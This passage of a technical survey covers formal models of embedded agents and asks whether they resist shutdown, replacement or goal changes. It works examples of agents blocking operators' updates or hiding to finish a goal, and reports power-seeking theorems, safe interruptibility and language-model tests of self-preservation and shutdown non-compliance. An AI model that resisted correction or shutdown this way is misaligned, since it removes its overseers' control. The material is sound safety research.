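where *λ*<sub>*T*</sub>(*α* | *x*) is the probability that *T*, with access to the oracle, really outputs *α*.

Letting the oracle randomise when *p* = *q*<sub>*α*</sub> prevents contradictions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, illustrate this with a contrary program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output *α*, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output *α*, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because the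 program would then always output *α*. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs *α* with probability one half, which equals *p*, so a random answer is allowed.

A program can find *q*<sub>*α*</sub> to any precision by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to an interval of about 0.001. The oracle also divides the probability that a program runs forever between the outputs 0 and 1. If a program outputs 0 with probability 0.5, outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must give the output 0 a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and the output 1 the rest. An agent that predicts with the oracle therefore has no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance.

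Reflective AIXI plans over all the worlds that a program with access to the oracle can generate. It is itself such a program, so a world it considers can contain another agent just like it. In matching pennies, if the oracle reported that the player who wants a match shows heads 60% of the time, the other would always show tails, and the first would then always show tails too, contradicting the report. Only a report of 50% for both players is consistent. Both players are then indifferent, and the oracle's random answers determine what they do. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes the general result that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

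Reflective AIXI also has an advantage in computability. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, but found a limit-computable version that is only nearly optimal. Later work showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and that reflective AIXI is limit-computable when it uses one of them. This matters for an embedded agent because an ordinary computer inside the world could at least run a program that converges to the ideal, although limit-computability puts no bound on how long that would take.

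The oracle also solves an old problem in game theory. A player who learns by Bayes' rule will learn to predict the others if the player's prior gives some weight to what they actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange when every player is choosing a best response to the others. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains all computable ones and the best responses to beliefs over the class. They prove that certain limit-computable players converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at first. These players use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

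All the players must consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. Suppose two drivers each have to pick a side of the road. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right, and there are reflective oracles for either outcome. Which oracle the drivers share therefore determines which side they pick, whereas real drivers would have to coordinate on a side themselves.

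Reflective AIXI is a partial model of an embedded agent. Its environment can contain agents as powerful as itself, which a proof-based agent facing the Löbian obstacle can't even approve as successors. But nothing in the environment can alter reflective AIXI's own choices. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they see a serious limitation in its unlimited computing power. It is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat self-improvement, because an agent that can already compute everything it needs has no obvious use for a faster computer.

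### Agents that learn what they will do

AIXI knows its own policy by definition, since it plans every future choice. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that has to learn its policy by watching itself. Self-AIXI keeps two sets of beliefs, one about its environment and one about its own policy, and updates the second whenever it acts. It then chooses

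$$\pi^S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here *w* and *ω* are the agent's current probabilities for each environment *ν* and each policy *π*, and *Q* is the value of taking action *a* now and following *π* afterwards. The agent therefore looks for the best action, assuming that it will afterwards behave as it usually does. Each choice slightly improves on its habits and becomes part of the record from which it predicts its own behaviour.

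Self-AIXI doesn't need AIXI's enormous search through future choices. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's in expectation. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues assume that the agent's prior over policies includes its own policy. They give no example of such a prior, but reflective oracles supply one. Wyeth objects more strongly to their other main assumption, that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which he thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion. His example is an agent that wants to get from one island to another and swims very well, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water.

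Suppose staying on the island is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. Self-AIXI has never been in the water, so it must guess what it would do there. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that it would swim, it values jumping at only 0.4 and stays. It then learns nothing about whether it would swim, so it may stay forever.

The same caution would help an agent whose choices really can change. In the earlier example of a lever that rewires whoever pulls it, the dualist planner overvalued the lever because it expected to choose freely afterwards. An agent that predicted its own later pulls could value the lever correctly. The more an agent trusts itself, the less it allows for interference, and Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is inherent.

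In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the disputed assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random in a small share of steps. The agent then tries every action often enough to learn what it does next, and they prove that it ends up close to optimal. They also introduce AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action over the next *H* steps and takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally acts at random.

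AIQI predicts its own future behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so it needs a grain of truth. A reflective oracle can again provide it. The agent also can't use the reward for the last *H* steps as data, because that reward hasn't fully arrived yet. Kim and Lee insert the reward totals into the history only at widely spaced steps, so that each total is complete by the time the agent needs it.

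AIQI's shortfall from the best possible value provably stays below any chosen *ε* eventually, if the designers set its parameters finely enough. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's and *ε* is 0.1, the proof requires reward totals over at least 66 steps and random actions in at most one step in 1,000.

Like other asymptotic guarantees, this one doesn't ensure that the agent survives. If one of two available actions is always fatal and AIQI acts at random on one step in 1,000, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of randomly taking the fatal action. It then has a 37% chance of surviving 2,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000.

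AIQI also differs from AIXI when it learns from records of other agents' behavior. If those agents always sank when they jumped into water, AIQI can conclude that jumping is worth 0, even though AIQI itself would swim. Kim and Lee prove that in some such cases AIQI stays well below the optimum, while AIXI would reach it.

### One prior for actions and observations

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, an agent that does not make this assumption. It applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as though the same kind of program produced both, and predicts the next observation from the history and the action.

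An action then counts as evidence about the world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, whichever button the agent presses. The agent presses red 90% of the time in the first world and 10% of the time in the second, and otherwise presses green. AIXI would value both buttons at 0.5. Joint AIXI values red at 0.9 and green at 0.1, because pressing red makes it likely that the agent is in the first world. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken.

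The joint prior can fail to learn even a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider one in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. If this environment has a weight of 1/1,000 in AIXI's prior, AIXI gives the correct echo a probability of one half or less at most nine times in its life, by the same kind of counting that limited the prediction-seeker's mistakes. Joint AIXI has no such bound for some sequences of actions, along which the probability it gives the correct echo falls below a fixed value less than 1 infinitely many times.

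The universal prior needs a program that accounts for the actions as well as the echoes, and these action sequences are uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter adapt the result from earlier work by Hutter and others on predicting selected digits of a sequence. The worst case involves actions chosen specifically to mislead the predictor. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself, so the theorem shows that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent fails.

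Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1, one of the three treatments of missing probability, makes a difference here. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns any deterministic computable environment along the history it experiences, whatever the actions. They think the result probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, but this is still open. Even if the agent learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, it may not take good ones.

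Wyeth then combined the joint prior with a reflective oracle. His self-reflective AIXI plans one step ahead, like Self-AIXI. The agent is itself one of the programs its prior covers, so the standard results on learning apply to its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth shows that, in this setting, the joint prior differs only by a constant factor from one that treats the agent and the world separately. An agent that starts with either prior can learn whether it and the world are connected.

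This agent can deal with radiation without the hardened agent's extra calculation. Once it has learned that it misbehaves in the hot room, it predicts the misbehaviour and values the room at 0.5. Wyeth also considers situations in which the agent's choice does not affect what it does. One can describe an overwrite as a permanent situation of this kind, in which the agent would score the future by what its body will do regardless of its choice. Ring and Orseau's 2011 recursion does the same when it follows the program that the environment returns.

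The hardened agent does better in one odd case, where something always swaps two actions. It learns to choose the wrong action so that the right one is performed. The self-reflective agent chooses the action it wants performed and gets the other.

Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent must be nearly optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the proof doesn't account for the fact that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Demski and colleagues' tiling theorem avoids a similar gap only by assuming that the agent doesn't underestimate its later choices. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

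In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues use joint prediction to study agents that resemble one another. They replace the environment with a *universe*, a hypothesis that covers the agent, how it learns and everything around it. An agent that meets a similar agent can then use its own behaviour to predict the other's.

Suppose two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 3*s* and defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so it cooperates when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal decision theorist always defects, reasoning that one player's choice can't affect the other's.

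Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior leads agents to expect some similarity to one another, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs about itself and the others. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices that no agent makes, so an agent can keep cooperating because it overestimates its similarity to the others. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that consider all computable universes and still have a grain of truth.

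### When the environment rewrites the learner

In nearly all of these models, the agent's own program stays unchanged. The clearest exception is the model in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis by Miles (2021) at the University of Kentucky, which is also the only one without theorems.

| Model | What the world can change in the agent | Survival or self-modification |
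|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Nothing | Not treated |
| Self-AIXI and AIQI | Nothing | Not treated |
| Joint AIXI | Nothing | Not treated |
| Self-reflective AIXI | The actions it performs | Loss of control, mostly by example |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Its hypotheses can include such changes | The main results concern prediction and games |
| Miles's agents | Sensors, possible actions, learning rule, existence | Both, in experiments |

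A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. In Miles's version, the transition rule takes the state, a list of agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents, so it can add, delete or alter agents. An agent consists of sensors, a set of possible actions and a "brain", a function that returns an action and the brain that will replace it. This agent is close to Ring and Orseau's fully modifiable agent, but uses an ordinary learning algorithm instead of the ideal planner.

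Miles's first test was a grid in which the agent had to walk to a goal. One square contained whisky, which permanently raised the share of random moves to 90%. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, walked onto the whisky and earned little from then on. When Miles added a square with coffee that undid the effect, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky. It didn't cope with soap, which erased its memory, because it also forgot what the soap had done.

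Miles's own algorithm, *just-copy-it*, tests self-modifications on a copy of the agent. When the agent's sensors indicate that an action would modify it, the agent creates a restricted copy that takes the action, watches the copy's reward for a fixed period and then deletes the copy. The agent makes the change to itself only if the copy did better than the agent had. In the grid, the agent avoided the soap and usually avoided the whisky. In a simulated file system, it ran a program that gave it a faster sorting method and rejected two others, one that would have removed its ability to sort and one that would have wiped its memory.

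The method needs a sensor that detects modifications and a world in which a copy's accidents don't harm the original. The test can also give the wrong answer. In one run the copy that drank the whisky happened to earn more, so the agent drank it too. The agent also turned down a better camera, because the copy couldn't learn to use the extra information within the test period. Miles notes that the test would miss a harm that took a million steps to appear.

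## Whether these theories predict resistance to a change of code or hardware

The agents of the earlier theories would judge an offer like the better camera by other standards than Miles's agent did. What they would do depends on what exactly changes, so it helps to sort substrate changes (replacements of the code, memory or hardware that realises an agent) into four kinds:

1. The same code moves to a new machine.
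2. A translation takes over, with different text but exactly the same behaviour.
3. An improved program with the same goal takes over.
4. A program with a different goal takes over.

An agent resists a change if it would give up something, such as a step of work, to prevent it. It invites a change if it would give up something to cause it, and it ignores a change if it would do neither.

### How a change affects an agent's plans

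Ring and Orseau's fully modifiable agent evaluates an action by following whatever program the environment returns. A new program can change that value only if it chooses different actions, the environment responds differently to its code, or the utility function refers to the code itself. Of the agents compared here, only the survival agent has such a utility function.

Hardware matters only in the 2012 definition, where the environment runs the agent, because in the earlier model an outside computer runs every program. The table therefore covers agents that have the 2011 utility functions but are run by the environment. The assumptions are that the agent correctly foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function, and that the environment doesn't read code.

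| Agent | Same code, new machine | Translation | Improved program | Different goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival agent | Accepts if its code is safer there | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Reward-seeker | Accepts if it expects more reward | Ignores | Accepts if the gain exceeds the cost | Accepts if the successor will get more reward |
| Goal-seeker | Accepts if the goal becomes likelier or closer | Ignores | Accepts if the goal becomes likelier or closer | Resists until it reaches its goal |
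| Knowledge-seeker | Accepts if it will learn more | Ignores | Accepts if the successor will learn more | Resists unless the successor will learn as much |
| Gödel machine | Moves if it can prove a gain | Keeps its old code | Switches if it can prove a gain | Switches if it can prove a gain by its present utility function |

### Moving to a safer machine

The following example comes from none of the papers. A reward-seeker counts the next 10 steps and earns 1 per step on a machine that fails for good with a risk of 5% per step. A step earns its reward only if the machine survives it, so staying is worth

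$$0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{10}\approx 7.6$$

Moving to a machine that never fails takes one step and leaves nine safe ones, so it is worth 9, and the agent moves. Waiting a step before moving is worth only 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, because the move takes a step whenever it happens. Moving and staying are worth the same at a failure risk of about 1.9% per step, and below that the agent stays.

The agent's choice also depends on its horizon. If the agent counts only six steps, staying is worth 5.03 and moving is worth 5, so it stays despite the 5% risk. The result also assumes that the agent counts the reward it will get on the new machine. An informed slot-centred agent from Orseau's 2014 papers counts only the rewards that arrive at its old location, so it would never move.

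The survival agent's choice depends on whether the move changes its text. If the text stays the same throughout the move, moving is worth 10, and the agent leaves if staying carries any risk. But a new machine often needs slightly different code. If the move changes a single character, every later step is worth 0 to this agent. It then refuses to move even if its current machine has a 50% risk of failure per step, because staying is still worth about 1.

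For the goal-seeker, each step of delay halves the value of success. If the goal is *n* steps away, staying is worth 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> · 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and moving, which takes one step, is worth half of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The agent therefore moves only when 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> is below one half, which happens when the goal is at least 14 steps away.

The knowledge-seeker is much more cautious. Suppose each working step halves the weight of the environments it hasn't ruled out, and a failed machine leaves that weight unchanged. Suppose also that only the weight after 10 steps counts. Moving leaves 2<sup>−9</sup> of the original weight, or about 0.002. Staying leaves about 0.096 on average, because an early failure would leave most of the weight in place. The agent would move at any risk above about 0.05%, roughly a fortieth of the reward-seeker's threshold.

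A Gödel machine with the basic hardware axioms can't represent the failure, so it calculates that staying is worth 10 and stays. If its designers add the failure rate to the axioms and describe the second machine as part of the environment, it can prove that moving is worth 9 and staying only 7.6, and move.

### Translations and improvements

Translating an agent's code doesn't change its actions, so if the text of programs has no effect on the world, the reward-seeker, goal-seeker and knowledge-seeker assign the same value to the old and new code. An operator could persuade the reward-seeker to accept the translation with a bonus of 0.01, but no bonus would persuade the survival agent, because its utility doesn't include reward.

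The Gödel machine also keeps its old code, because it switches only for a strict gain and a translation is only equally good. It can prove that the two are equally good without running into the Löbian obstacle, because proving that two programs always act alike doesn't require trusting the conclusions of either. In practice a translation usually runs a little faster or slower than the original, so the agents treat it as better or worse.

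A program can be improved only where computing power is limited. The 2011 agents already have unlimited computing power, so where a program's text has no effect on the world, no other program can choose better actions, judged by the agents' own beliefs. The case is different when the world runs the agent. For example, a reward-seeker that earns 0.6 per step might be offered an upgrade that raises this to 0.7 after one lost step. Over 10 steps it would earn 6.3 with the upgrade and 6 without it, so it accepts. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the new program is broken and will earn nothing, the expected reward from upgrading falls to 5.67, and it refuses. An agent with no attachment to its code can therefore turn down a real improvement because it doubts that the programmers got it right.

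The survival agent of 2011 would refuse even an upgrade that made it better at surviving. The Game of Life agent of 2012 would accept an upgrade that left its "heart" intact.

The Gödel machine handles doubt about a new program by requiring a proof before it switches. If the new program also acts on proofs in the same theory, the Löbian obstacle may make that proof impossible. The machine then keeps its old code, but it doesn't resist in the sense defined above. Its basic axioms imply that nothing outside can change its program, so it has no reason to spend any computation on blocking an operator's update.

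### A program with a different goal

The reward-seeker doesn't object to a new goal as such, because it cares only about its successor's reward. If operators replace a chess program with one that sorts mail and reward both equally, a reward-seeker ignores the change. If the mail sorter will receive more reward, it invites the change. It resists only if the successor will receive less, for example because the successor won't use the delusion box.

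The goal-seeker resists more firmly. Suppose a robot needs ten more steps to finish its wall, and its operators want to replace it with a program that will never build one. Replacement is worth 0. Hiding for 20 steps and then finishing the wall is worth 2<sup>−30</sup>, about one billionth, which is still more than 0. The robot therefore accepts any delay if it can still finish afterwards. Its resistance ends once it has seen the finished wall.

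The knowledge-seeker resists the change unless the new program will learn as much by the step that counts toward its utility. The Gödel machine must prove that a change is a gain under its present utility function before making it. If that function is expected reward, as in Schmidhuber's typical case, the machine can adopt a program with a different goal for the same reason the reward-seeker can.

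These predictions depend on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent would welcome a new goal that was easy to satisfy, even if its previous goal had been to build a wall.

### Any response can be optimal

The predictions differ because the agents' utility functions differ. Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation does not specify the utility function or the environment, so it allows all three responses to a replacement, which a small example world is enough to show.

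Suppose utility is summed over ten equally weighted steps. On the first step, a program can block a planned replacement, carry on working or ask to be replaced. Blocking and asking each use up that step. The operators then never replace a program that blocks, replace one that carries on with probability one half, and always replace one that asks. The replacement does the work equally well. The table gives the expected totals for three utility functions.

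| Utility is 1 at each step in which | Block | Carry on | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original program is in place | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| the replacement is in place | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| either program is working | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The best response is to block in the first row, ask in the second and carry on in the third. No program could beat these three scores, because the replacement can't arrive before the second step.

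Varying the environment has the same effect. If utility is always the reward, and the world gives a reward of 1 when the condition in one of the rows holds, the best program for a reward-seeker is again the one with the highest total in that row. Orseau and Ring describe a world that rewards every program except one. If that world checks the code at every step, the excluded program can get a reward only by getting itself replaced.

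In every case, a program does best to resist a change if its own future is worth more than its successor's, even after subtracting the value lost by blocking the change. It does best to invite replacement if the successor's future is worth more, even after subtracting the value lost by asking for it. The equation alone doesn't determine the value of either future, so it doesn't predict whether a program will resist. Once programmers have specified the rest, the equation does determine which program to choose.

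### Counting reward functions

Perhaps most utility functions favour resistance, even though some don't. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about which choices are optimal for most reward functions. The theorems cover worlds with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

Their definition of "most" uses shuffled versions of a reward function. A reward function gives each state a number, and its shuffled versions assign those numbers to the states in every possible way. An option wins for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

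Suppose a robot can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "switched off". If it maximises only its long-run average reward, it goes to the state with the highest reward. When the four rewards differ, "switched off" has the highest in a quarter of the ways to assign them to the states, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. With 1,000 such states, it avoids shutdown in 99.9% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues illustrate the general result with Pac-Man, ignoring its usual score. Death leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes within reach, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

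They also define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a randomly drawn reward function, *V*\* is the best value the agent can achieve under it, and *γ* is the discount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers. Seeking power is usually but not always optimal. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3.

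These theorems can't simply fill the gap in the 2012 equation, because their agent is outside the world's state. Its policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and no event in the world can change that rule. The model can represent a shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, but it can't directly represent a rewrite of the agent's code.

We can add some rewrites to these theories by hand. Becoming a simpleton resembles being shut down, because the agent has no more choices. Counting options gives no reason to resist a translation, which leaves them all open. An improvement can't occur, because the policy is already optimal. If a successor with a different goal always settles in one state that the original agent could also reach, keeping control is at least as good for every reward function. With four possible states, it is strictly better in three quarters of the shuffles. This favours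 resistance, but only if resisting doesn't lower long-run reward and the environment responds the same way whichever program is in control. The second condition fails when the environment's response depends on the agent's code.

It is also unclear what the count implies about any particular agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, regardless of what it would do if its values were shuffled. The shuffles also aren't equally likely in practice. Turner and colleagues accept this because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

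Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and there are three other places to settle, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 12 of every 15 shuffles. By the same argument as before, most agents would go there and stay. Thorstad concludes that either Dreamland easily solves the shutdown problem, or a sophisticated agent would regard its states as much the same, in which case counting them separately was misleading. The second option is more plausible. The theorems would still hold, but they would be a weak basis for prediction because the count depends on how finely a modeller divides the world into states.

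Later work relaxes the assumption that agents behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results bring the theory closer to trained agents, but they are still based on counting goals and don't establish which goal a given agent has.

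### When the learning algorithm decides

Two agents with the same rewards in the same world can differ in whether they learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how operators could repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid the stop button.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. Trips therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its operators wanted it to prefer the trips. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

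Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of the agent's policy. If *π* is the policy the agent has learned and *π*<sup>INT</sup> is the one the operators impose, such as stopping all movement, the agent chooses action *a* after history *h* with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

*I*(*h*) indicates whether to interrupt the agent, given the history *h*, for instance because someone has pressed the button. *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that the agent obeys an interruption. It is part of the agent's design and rises towards 1 over time. It can't equal 1 from the start, because constant interruptions might prevent the agent from exploring enough to learn its task.

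An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy, apart from the interruptions, approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This differs from planning optimally with the interruptions included. In one example, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where interruptions force it to take an action that earns 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the first place is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2. If the agent obeys the interruptions at least half the time, the second place is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account avoids it.

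Two standard algorithms behave differently here. Both keep an estimate *Q* of the value of each action in each state, and update it after every step using the reward and the estimated value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. A forced action therefore doesn't lower its estimate of the state in which the interruption happened. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if it was forced, so it learns to value states with interruptions less. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent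 can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent learned to avoid a similar interruption, the one-step deletion of its program. A Q-learner in the same position would keep triggering the deletion if doing so brought enough reward.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. At step *t*, their agent obeys an interruption with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, this is about 86% after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. They leave open whether the probability can rise faster.

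The guarantee covers interruptions after which the agent resumes control. If a new program permanently replaces the old one, the old agent learns nothing afterwards, but an agent that plans ahead could still foresee the replacement. Safe interruptibility also makes the agent act as if it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to prepare. If operators stop a robot every night at 2 am, it may still pick up a heavy load at 1.59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, in which the agent accepts the interruption and also plans for it.

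### Tests of language models

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that many language models sometimes keep working after being asked to stop, or argue against being replaced, at rates that vary greatly with the model and the situation. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models shutdown requests whose origin the models could verify, and measured average non-compliance between 0.8% and 3.6% in three settings. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) recorded self-preservation and similar shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. They note that ambiguous instructions explain much of the high rate of resistance in an earlier experiment. These findings neither confirm nor refute the formal results, because nobody knows which utility function, if any, describes a language model, and without one the theories are compatible with any rate.

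### Experiments that could separate the agents

A better test would use agents whose rewards and learning algorithms the experimenters control, and make them give up reward to resist. The clearest prediction is that a reward-seeker's resistance depends on how much it expects its successor to earn. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step, counts reward over 10 steps and can use one step to block a replacement. Blocking leaves it nine steps of reward, or 7.2 in total, so a reward-seeker should block only successors that it expects to earn less than 0.72 per step, while a survival agent should block all of them.

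A language-model experiment found something similar, though without rewards. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of its replacement. Most models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases. They did so less often when the new system had a larger lead. In one model, describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate from 33% to 17%. These decreases fit an agent that cares about its successor's results, but the models may also have been playing the role the prompt gave them.

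Exact translations of an agent's code would test whether it values its text or its behaviour. If speed and reliability stay the same, only an agent that values the text itself should accept a loss to avoid one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) changed what models identified with by training them on statements about what "I" refers to, none of which contained preferences. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. They approved a handover to an identical copy in 74% of cases and to an unrelated model in 18%. For models that identified with a single running process, the rates were 11% and 5%. This resembles the difference between Orseau's copy-centred and slot-centred agents, but Hao and Ho measured choices between written options, which the models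 never acted on.

A goal-seeker should resist only until it reaches its goal, so the timing of resistance could identify one. Biyani and colleagues varied when the request arrived but found no consistent pattern. On one set of programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On another, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%.

A third test varies the risk of failure and the agent's horizon. A reward-seeker with a 10-step horizon should leave a machine that has a 5% risk of failure, but with a six-step horizon it should stay. If an agent leaves in both cases, or stays however high the risk, something other than expected reward must be driving its choice.

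Finally, experimenters could change only the learning algorithm and keep the world, the rewards and the stop button the same. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems predict that Sarsa will learn to avoid the button in worlds like their example and that Q-learning won't. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safe in this way. This is the most important case for language models, because developers commonly use such methods to train them with rewards.
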